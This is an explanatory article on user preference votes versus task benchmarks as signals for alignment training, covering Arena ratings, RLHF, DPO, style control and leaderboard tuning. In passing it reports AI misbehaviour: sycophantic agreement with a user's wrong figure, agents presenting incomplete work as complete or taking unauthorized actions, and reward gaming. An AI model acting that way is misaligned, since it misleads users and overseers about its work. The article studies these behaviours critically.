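# User preference or task benchmarks: which signal should guide alignment training when they diverge

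## What are the two signals, and how do they enter training?

Alignment training is the part of a language model's development in which developers try to make the model behave as they intend. It is part of post-training, which comes after the model has learned to predict text from the web and other sources. Developers need some indication of which answers are better, and they rely mostly on two signals. A preference signal is any record of which answer people like, such as a vote between two chatbots or a thumbs-up. A task benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored by a rule, a test or a judge, regardless of which answer the user liked. The two signals often agree, but when they don't, the developer has to decide which one the model should follow.

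Suppose a shop owner tells a chatbot that sales rose from $40,000 to $50,000, calculates this as 20% growth, and asks whether the figure can go into a letter to the bank. One reply says only that the figure is wrong, because an increase of $10,000 on a base of $40,000 is 25%. Another reply congratulates the owner on a strong year, confirms the 20% and offers to draft the letter. A task benchmark with 25% in its answer key gives the blunt reply one point and the agreeable reply none. The preference signal depends on who is reading. Owners who redo the calculation will probably choose the blunt reply, but those who don't may well choose the agreeable one, and if six in ten readers choose it, the preference signal will favor the wrong answer.

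The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the "chosen" answer in a preference pair is only the better of the two. Both may be right or both wrong, so a wrong answer can be marked "chosen" in normal labeling, without a clerical error.

### Where preferences come from

The best-known public source of user preference data is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models that the platform picks. The visitor may continue the conversation, then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers. The platform reveals the names only after the vote, so nobody can vote for a model on its reputation. The paper that introduced the method, *Chatbot Arena*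 (2024), announced the release of a dataset of 100,000 such votes.

The data company Scale AI collects votes inside an ordinary chat application. Occasionally, the user sees another model's answer beside the current model's and picks one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that coding made up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Most of the rest was everyday conversation, which may limit how well the ranking measures performance on difficult work.

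Developers also pay annotators to compare answers. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, annotators marked on an eight-step scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another, but the developers kept only which answer they preferred. Lambert estimates that a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. Unlike Arena visitors, who vote without instructions, annotators work from long written instructions about priorities and awkward cases, so their choices reflect the developer's policy as well as their own taste.

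A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easier to collect than a side-by-side choice but cruder, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares how they respond. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in such tests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Usage is the least direct preference signal, because the developer has to infer a preference from what the user does next, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab.

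### From votes to a rating

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry rating. Each model gets one number, R, and the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual 400-point scale the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so the higher-rated model wins with probability 1/1.562, or about 64%. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for its own human vote, which compared models that ten AI agents had post-trained from one starting model. For a gap of 8 points, 10^(−0.02) is about 0.955, so the probability is 1/1.955, or about 51%. A model that leads a leaderboard by 8 points would therefore win only about 512 of a thousand votes against the runner-up.

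Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 50 points to every model changes no prediction. Scale AI therefore fixes one model at 1,000 and measures the others from there. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS originally used the Elo system from chess, which suits players who improve because it adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. Most chatbot versions do not change after release, and the whole voting history is available, so in December 2023 LMSYS switched to fitting all votes at once, as its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains.

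The ratings have error bars, too. In Scale AI's first table, these extended roughly five to ten points either side of each score, so an 8-point lead could fall within the margin of error. Arena also publishes a style-controlled rating, which estimates how models would rank if their answers were similar in style.

The rating formula has no separate term for correctness, so a correct answer raises a model's rating only to the extent that voters notice it is correct and care. If six in ten voters preferred the agreeable reply on every prompt, the model that wrote it would be rated about 70 points above its blunt competitor.

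### Task benchmarks and verifiable rewards

The simplest task benchmarks are sets of questions with an answer key. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon post-trained an open model, uses several typical ones. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 short-answer problems a year. GPQA-Diamond has 198 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword.

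In an agentic benchmark, the model acts over many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems from real software projects. The model edits the code, and tests check whether the repair works. In Tau2-Bench, the model plays a customer-service agent for a shop, an airline or a telephone company, while another program plays the customer. Both can change the shared records. A conversation that leaves a booking in the wrong state fails, even if it is fluent.

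Some task benchmarks measure something close to user preference. Arena-Hard v2 uses difficult open-ended prompts from Chatbot Arena, and a language model judges whether a new answer beats one from an older GPT-4 model. It is a task benchmark because the tasks are fixed and no users vote, but it estimates something much like taste. Nine of the twenty benchmarks that Huang and colleagues ran depend on a language-model judge.

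Developers can also use a check of this kind as a training signal, called a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says the main attraction is that the reward doesn't depend on a learned model of human taste, which leaves one fewer component to game. Developers have since extended the idea to tasks without a single right answer, where a judge model marks a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable" and adds that they involve taste again.

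### Post-training, step by step

A pretrained model mostly just continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, various dates and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers to reproduce those answers one token at a time. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million. The resulting model answers questions in the expected form, but it has not yet been trained to distinguish the better of two acceptable answers.

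For that, developers have the model write several answers to each prompt and ask people to choose. From the choices they train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preference and puts a number, r, on any answer. The mathematics is Bradley–Terry again, with two answers in place of two chatbots. Training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will ever read. It will also repeat whatever the annotators tended to get wrong, at the same scale.

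Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards text that scores well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward. In production, the textbook sequence of fine-tuning, reward modeling and RLHF is rarely a single pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers repeatedly revising the preference data and the reward model.

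Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. In words, the chosen answer should gain more probability than the rejected one, relative to the start. The comparison matters. When the developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) simply fine-tuned further on the chosen answers, every evaluation score fell; DPO on the same data produced gains.

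Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards came into wide use later and is now the usual way to train reasoning. In the common variant, the model makes many attempts at one problem, and the update favours attempts that did better than the rest of the group. If four of sixteen attempts at the shop owner's sum end in the correct answer, 25%, those four receive a reward of 1, the others receive 0, and the model shifts towards whatever it did in the four. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing. For this reason, the Amazon team removed mathematics and reasoning problems that the model already solved more than 80% of the time, along with those it never solved. The reward ignores tone, so a curt reply and a considerate one get the same reward if both end in 25%.

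In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. This summary is useful as long as "judgment" means passing a check.

The order of these steps varies. Tülu 3 followed the order described here, with training on about a million preference pairs and then a short run on some 10,000 verifiable problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, the large run on verifiable rewards came early, and the final stage combined verifiable problems with preference reward models. Some developers in 2026 train nine or more specialist models separately and then combine their skills in one model.

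Chang and colleagues at Amazon placed RLHF last of eight training stages because they judged its reward the easiest to game, and a late stage leaves less training time in which to game it. The stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the mathematics and instruction-following tests they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. So a preference stage need not damage task performance, although coding and instruction following got noticeably worse when the same team trained on an unfiltered set of prompts. The gains are in estimated preference, since the training signal came from a reward model and the win rates came from a language-model judge, with no users voting.

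### Three places where a signal acts

The two signals enter training most obviously through the reward. A developer usually blends several rewards, and their weights matter as much as which rewards are included. The rewards OpenAI lists cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

Developers also use a signal to choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) saved one after each of fifteen passes through its data. Prediction error on held-out examples, the usual statistical measure, was lowest after the second pass, but a model judging written answers rated the checkpoint from the eleventh pass best. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that also uses a model as judge, the second checkpoint won 16.5% of its comparisons and the eleventh won 29.77%. Both came from the same training run, so the choice of signal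 alone determined which one to keep.

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small model that condenses material for coding agents. The checkpoint from step 2,200 had marginally the best overall metrics, but the developers released the one from step 2,000, partly because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four of their tests on real workloads.

The release decision comes last. OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small share of users before it launches an update. Other companies put unreleased models into Arena under codenames, often in several variants. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors' votes can influence "which models move forward".

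Choosing which model to release by user votes optimises for those votes, even if none of them enter the training data. Suppose a company tests twenty variants in Arena and ships the one with the highest rating. Users then get the variant that was best at winning votes, along with the traits that helped it win. If the next version starts from that variant, those traits accumulate. Selection is easier to overlook than reinforcement learning. It is also weaker, because it can only pick from what training has produced, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps towards higher reward.

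Part of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead on a benchmark is luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect across 75 training runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They split the test questions in half and picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero. The runs were small and mostly mathematical, so the figures may not carry over to a frontier model, but the mechanism is general.

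More test questions or more votes will reduce the effect of luck, but they won't fix a signal that tracks the wrong thing. With a million votes, a company could very reliably identify the variant people like best, even if that variant gets percentages wrong. Lambert makes the same distinction between overfitting, where a model does well on familiar examples but poorly on new ones of the same task, and over-optimisation, where the score really improves but the thing it stood for does not. Goodhart's law is the general statement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies to benchmarks as much as to votes, since AI companies pick a handful of evaluations and work to raise their scores on them.

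### Alignment and capability

Capability is what a model can do, and alignment is whether it does what it should. A model that confirms the owner's wrong percentage has an alignment problem if it could have computed the right one, and lacks a capability if it couldn't.

Task benchmarks mostly measure capability, and only under test conditions. A perfect score on AIME shows that a model can solve the problems, but not whether it would volunteer an unwelcome correction or stay within its instructions when nobody checks. Preference signals contain some information about conduct, because people tend to dislike rudeness, evasion and obvious falsehood. But that information is mixed with the effects of tone, length and mood, and it covers only what voters can notice, so they can't reward a model for a correct calculation they can't check.

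Huang and colleagues instructed ten AI agents to train the strongest assistant they could and did not mention safety. All ten produced a working assistant. Three of the assistants gave more harmful help than the untrained base model on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts that tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Some of that increase may come from capability itself, since a base model that cannot finish an answer cannot give much help, harmful or otherwise. Either way, better general scores did not bring better conduct. StrongREJECT is itself a task benchmark, and benchmarks of this sort do test conduct, but each covers one kind of behaviour, in situations that its designers thought of beforehand.

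In the shop owner's case, neither signal shows why the agreeable model confirmed 20%. It may be unable to do the sum, or it may go along with whatever the user has just asserted. The benchmark score is zero and the votes are the same either way. To tell the two apart, someone has to give the model the sum without the owner's figure. If it answers 25%, it could already do the sum, and the fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or praising the user when the case calls for correction or doubt.

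## How far do preference rankings and benchmark rankings disagree?

Arena adds up many thousands of choices like the one between the blunt reply and the agreeable one, and its ranking can differ sharply from a benchmark ranking. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text board for 16–22 November 2026 with a rating of 1527, Meta's Muse Wonder fourth with 1511 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. That month, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through a set of benchmarks and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Muse Wonder 44.

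### How large the gaps were in November 2026

Some of the rating differences are within the margin of error. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating has a margin of ±10 points and Fable 5.2's has a margin of ±9. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 9²), or about 13 points. Carbon leads by 24, so voters probably did prefer it, though only enough for it to win about 53% of votes against Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder leads Fable 5.2 by 8 points, but its own margin is ±6, which makes the margin on that difference about 11. The votes therefore don't establish which of the two people prefer, although Fable 5.2 is 21 points ahead on the benchmarks.

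Another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, shows the same pattern at a matching effort setting. A week earlier it ranked tenth on the text board, scoring 1497 ±5 from nearly 27,000 votes, as IT之家 reported. It scores 37 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* calls below average because the median for comparable models is 44.

Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists the same model, also at maximum effort, at 53 on version 4.3. The choice of tests also affects the score. Version 5.0 covers knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, and weighting these categories differently would give somewhat different totals.

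The text votes also barely reflected progress that showed up on the benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored four points above Fable 5 on the September version of the index, but on the November text board they were one point apart, at 1503 and 1504. Anthropic models held places five to ten on that board, from the old Claude Opus 4.6 to the new Fable 5.2, and only five points separated them.

The order of the models changes on Arena's other boards, so the ranking on one board doesn't show that voters can't recognize a better model. In the table below, the first two columns come from votes, and the third comes from a measure of agent work explained later. Ratings on different boards use different scales, so only the ranks and the gaps within a column are meaningful.

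| Model | Text votes | Web-development votes | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1513) | 6th (1765) | 3rd (18.29%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1506) | 2nd (1819) | 2nd (19.12%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1503) | 1st (1824) | 1st (27.44%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | outside top ten | 5th (1766) | 7th (13.91%) |

Fable 5.2 trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 24 points in text but leads it by 55 in web development, enough to win about 58% of votes, though the effort settings for the two Claude models differ slightly between boards. No OpenAI model was in the top ten for text that week, but four, including GPT-6.2 Astra, were in the top ten for web development. Both boards are based on preference votes. A visitor who asks for a web page can open it and see whether the buttons work, whereas a visitor who asks a question in a chat often has to take the answer on trust. So part of the disagreement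 between votes and benchmarks comes from what people ask for and what they can check.

### Which abilities do votes follow?

A benchmark average mixes many abilities, and votes may follow some of them more than others. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tried to find out which. They ran 60 models on 44 benchmarks and applied factor analysis, a method psychologists use to infer a few underlying traits from many test scores. It treats each score as

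score = Σ (model's level of a skill × benchmark's dependence on that skill) + remainder

and looks for the smallest set of skills that reproduces the pattern of scores. They settled on eight, and named each after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

Thirteen of the models also had Arena ratings. For these, Maimon and colleagues calculated Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The average of the eight skills had a ρ of 0.73 with Arena, but the individual skills varied widely:

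| Skill | ρ with Arena rating |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialist question answering | 0.65 |
| Reading long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Truthful instruction following | 0.25 |
| Precision and faithfulness to sources | 0.12 |
| Fine-grained entailment and bias | −0.81 |

(Entailment means that one sentence follows from another.) Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall, and give too little credit to abilities that take careful checking to notice. They attribute the negative figure in the last row to voters finding cautious, formal models less helpful.

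The evidence is thin, though. With 13 models, a rank correlation must be beyond roughly ±0.55 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only three of the eight skills pass this test, the top two in the table and the bottom one. The skill names are also questionable. Pythia-Chat-7B, a small and fairly old model, is one of the two best at "graduate-level reasoning", which suggests that this factor may be measuring something else. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlates strongly with Arena, so voters are not indifferent to numerical correctness in general.

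A plain average of the benchmark scores tracked Arena better than the eight skills did, with a ρ of about 0.86. One benchmark, a version of HotpotQA in which the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97. That result will be partly due to luck, since it is the best match out of 44 benchmarks on 13 models, but the correlation for the average is also high. Votes and benchmarks mostly agreed for this set of models, which ranged from two-billion-parameter models to commercial systems such as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

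### Whose votes, and on which prompts?

A leaderboard pools the votes of people who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for individual Arena users, using public votes on 20 models from 2023. Of 13,383 users, 115 had voted at least 25 times. For these 115, Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to each user's votes had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.04 with the pooled ranking, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of them. Taken literally, this means the leaderboard would not help predict which model a typical user prefers.

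That reading is probably too strong. When Gârbacea and colleagues applied Elo ratings to the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43. They take the lower figure as a sign that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste. A simpler explanation is that there were too few votes. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average, and each vote involves two models, so a user saw each of the 20 models about six times. If a user has seen a model twice and preferred it both times, nothing in the Bradley–Terry fit limits how high its rating can go, and a few such cases can distort a ranking. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by a limited amount, which reduces the noise.

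Splitting a user's votes into two halves and ranking the models on each could separate taste from noise. If the two rankings disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the pooled ranking, the problem is scarce data. For now, the Elo result is safer to rely on. It implies that individual preferences lean towards the pooled order, but that many users would still be better served by a model other than the top-ranked one.

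Preference rankings also depend on which prompts users submit. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development, more than twice the share in Scale AI's chat application. Model rankings differed between topics, so a platform with fewer programmers might have produced a different leaderboard even if its users voted just as sincerely.

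Some votes carry hardly any information. Over a thousand of the prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there", which most models answer in much the same way. Voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

An answer's position on the screen also affects votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into side-by-side battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term to the rating formula for each bias. Such corrections are possible when the platform can record the cause of a bias, such as the answer's position, but it's harder to correct for a voter who doesn't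 know the right answer.

### Tuning a model for the leaderboard

Preference and benchmark rankings can disagree simply because voters like different things from what benchmarks test, but a developer can also widen the disagreement by training a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, and publicized an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta had earned that rating with an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation, which people could not download. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, TechCrunch reported that month.

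The two versions shared a name and much of their training, so the thirty-place difference gives some idea of how far a developer can move a rating without a new underlying model. Nobody outside Meta could run the chat version on the usual benchmarks, so the difference doesn't prove that it was worse at tasks. The rating misled buyers, who would have assumed it described a product they could use.

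Private testing can raise a rating even without special training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes how some companies entered several unreleased models in Arena, looked at the scores and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, according to the paper.

Part of the gain is luck, as it is when a developer keeps the best of many checkpoints. If the 27 variants had been identical copies, each rated with a margin of error of ±10 points (about two standard errors), the highest rating would on average have been about 10 points too high. That was the gap between fourth and tenth place in November 2026. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live platform and found that submitting identical checkpoints and keeping the best result raised the score, and that submitting different checkpoints raised it further.

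Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed visitors models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta far more often than models from other developers. Developers receive data from the battles their models take part in, so 61.4% of the data went to companies with proprietary models. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where a language model replaces the human voters, rose significantly with each increase. They see a risk of overfitting, since the gain may be specific to the kinds of prompts and answers common on Arena, though a developer could defend it as learning what users want.

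Bradley–Terry can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. If Arena retires the models in the middle of the chain, the ratings on either side no longer share a scale. Arena retired open models more often than proprietary ones.

### Agent work

Evidence is mixed on whether preference and performance agree better in agent work. One would expect them to, because the user often sees a finished product and may know within minutes whether it runs.

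Arena opened a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, in June 2026. A visitor hands over a whole job, such as building a website, and works with a single model that the platform picks at random. There is no second answer to compare it with. Because the choice is random, Arena can estimate a model's effect by subtraction:

effect of model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome across all models

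As of November 18, 2026, Arena calculates this for four outcomes and takes their plain average, which it calls net improvement:

- Task completion, formerly "confirmed success", depends on whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise versus complaint counts messages such as "looks great" and "this is broken".
- Steerability depends on whether the user accepts the agent's response after a correction.
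- Bash reliability measures how often the agent's command-line calls fail through its own mistake.

Separating these four signals improves on a single vote, since a user can approve a job while complaining about how it went. But three of the four still depend on the user's reaction, and only the last resembles a task benchmark. An "approve" click from the shop owner would count as a completed task even if the letter to the bank said 20%. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete when they could have pointed out what was missing. In October 2026 it launched a separate Alignment Index, which tracks false claims of completion, unauthorized actions, and statements wrongly attributed to the user.

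Equal weights also don't give the signals equal influence, because the signal on which models differ most has the largest effect on the order. In the week of 9–15 November, Fable 5.2 was 74 points above average on praise and Gemini 4 Carbon was 41 points above. On steerability they were at 33 and 19. A week later, Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Neon by nine points in net improvement but by less than four in confirmed success. So praise seems to have contributed much more to Fable 5.2's lead than confirmed success did, although its praise score has a wide margin of ±12.7.

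Rankings also depend on how each measure is defined. Until September 30, Arena's steerability measure counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to score, and it got no credit for being right the first time. Arena now counts every turn it can judge.

### Developers' ratings against coding benchmarks

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared user ratings and benchmarks directly, using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that can run on different language models. Whenever the agent stopped, its chat window prompted the user for a rating from one to five stars. The study covered 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users doing their own work, but only about 5% of sessions received a rating. To use the unrated sessions, Chen and colleagues developed a method called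 PULSE, which trains a model to predict satisfaction from features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether code was pushed to the project.

Each new conversation went to one of two models at random. In the first test, users were about 6% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the second, they were about 8% less satisfied with OpenAI's GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Rated sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that people gave up earlier.

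GPT-5, however, beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues sorted the user sessions into the seven matching kinds of task and found that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four. The clearest conflict was in writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower. For repairing the automated checks that run on a project's code, both measures favored GPT-5 by more than 20 points.

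The evidence is weak for the study's best-known claim, that benchmarks and ratings were negatively correlated in this second test. Chen and colleagues give the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers they print yield about +0.3. With seven points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. The overall result may also be less precise than reported. PULSE reportedly narrows the margins of error by about 40%, but its predictions correlate with real ratings at only 0.29, which under the standard formula would allow a narrowing of about 4%. The study is still informative, because GPT-5 won most of the benchmarks but pleased its users less in the same agent.

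Developers can misjudge how much AI tools help them, even on their own work. In an early 2025 trial, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

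In February 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and those who did were not typical. The slowdown therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to current tools. The finding relevant to preference signals is that professionals judging their own work on familiar code were wrong about whether the tool had saved time at all. A star rating after a session may therefore reflect satisfaction fairly well but be a poor measure of productivity.

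The trial also raises doubts about benchmarks. The models did well on coding tests at the time but did not make experienced developers faster in their own projects.

### Close models and distant ones

Preference rankings and benchmark rankings agree well when the models are far apart in ability. On a list Arena published in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a text rating of 1506, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, had 1306. That 200-point gap means Fable 5 would win about 76% of votes against Granite. Few reasoning or coding benchmarks would reverse that order.

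The gaps are much smaller near the top. In November 2026, the first-ranked model on the text leaderboard scored 1527 and the thirtieth scored 1482, so the thirtieth would win about 44 of every hundred votes against the first.

A simple model shows why the correlation drops. Suppose that each ranking scores a model by its general ability plus something of its own, such as the voters' taste in one case and the quirks of the tests in the other. If these extra parts are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two scores is

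r = (spread of ability)² / [(spread of ability)² + (spread of extra part)²]

Suppose the extra part has a standard deviation of 30 points. Over the whole field, where ability might have a standard deviation of 100 points, r is 10,000/10,900, or about 0.92. With the same voters and tests, r falls to 225/1,125, or 0.2, among the leading models, where the standard deviation of ability might be only 15 points.

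The numbers are invented, but the studies fit the pattern. Maimon and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 over a wide range of models. In the OpenHands study, ratings and benchmarks broadly agreed that a new Claude model was better than the old one, but disagreed about two strong rivals. A high correlation over the whole field, often cited as evidence that one signal can stand in for the other, does support using votes to tell a strong model from a weak one. But a developer mid-training usually chooses between checkpoints or variants that differ less than the top thirty models on Arena do, and for that choice the correlation offers almost no assurance that the version people prefer also does the task better.

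## How much of a preference vote is about style?

When two models are close in ability, the presentation of their answers may decide the vote. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking Chatbot Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. Both answers were long and detailed, and they broadly agreed but emphasized different points. Goedecke couldn't tell which was better, and argues that voters in that position choose the longer, chattier answer. If so, votes and benchmarks disagree partly because of presentation, and a ranking that corrects for it should agree better with the benchmarks.

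### Adding style to the rating formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the adjustment known as style control. It adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ[ (ln 10 / 400) × (R_A − R_B) + Σ γ × z ]

The first term is the old formula, since the logistic function σ turns the rating gap into the same probability as before. The second term is a sum over style features, where z measures how much more of a feature answer A contains than answer B does, and γ measures how strongly voters reward that feature. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (the word pieces that models process), headers, lists and bold passages.

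To get z, LMSYS takes the relative difference,

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and standardizes it, so that z = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation across all battles. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives a relative difference of 0.33. For 520 tokens against 500 it is only 0.02, although the gap is again 20 tokens.

The fitting procedure estimates the ratings and the γ values together. Because each model has its own rating, γ depends mostly on how results vary across battles between the same two models. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the γ for length goes up.

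LMSYS estimated style coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. In an invented example, model A has 1,280 rating points and model B has 1,250 before the style adjustment, and A's answers are one standard deviation higher than B's in both length and bold text. The style term is 0.249 + 0.019 = 0.268. Dividing by ln 10 / 400, or 0.00576, converts this to about 47 rating points, of which length accounts for 43. A led by 30 points before the adjustment, so it is 17 points behind afterward. If the models differed only in style, A would win about 57% of votes.

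On the real leaderboard, the adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from joint sixth to eighteenth, GPT-4o-mini from joint sixth to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth up to tenth. The total adjustment is more reliable than the individual γ values. When LMSYS left length out, the γ for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists and the list count then captured some of the effect of length.

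Huang and colleagues point out that Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on the November 2026 text board therefore presumably already accounts for style, so these four features can't explain it.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone to the formula, using a language model to classify each answer. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones, which suggests that the blunt reply to the shop owner starts at a disadvantage. But most of the positive answers' lead probably reflects which models write cheerfully, because the tone effects were small once the formula also included the models' ratings and the formatting (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, against 0.238 for length). The effect of emoji was practically zero, contrary to Goedecke's view that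 voters reward emoji-filled answers.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also examines loading time and finds that users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought.

### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

The largest recent test uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive French-language votes on 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user could see at the time and left out anything the models wrote later. Zilinskas works for the platform.

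They measured five kinds of formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The obvious measure of variety, the ratio of different words to total words, falls automatically as a text gets longer, so they calculated it within a moving window of 50 words and averaged the results.

When all the features were included in one statistical model, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning a vote. The increase was 16.8% for vocabulary variety and 8.3% for length, while readability made little difference. Between two otherwise equal language models, the one with an extra standard deviation of bold text would win about 53% of votes, and the one with an extra standard deviation of vocabulary variety would win about 54%.

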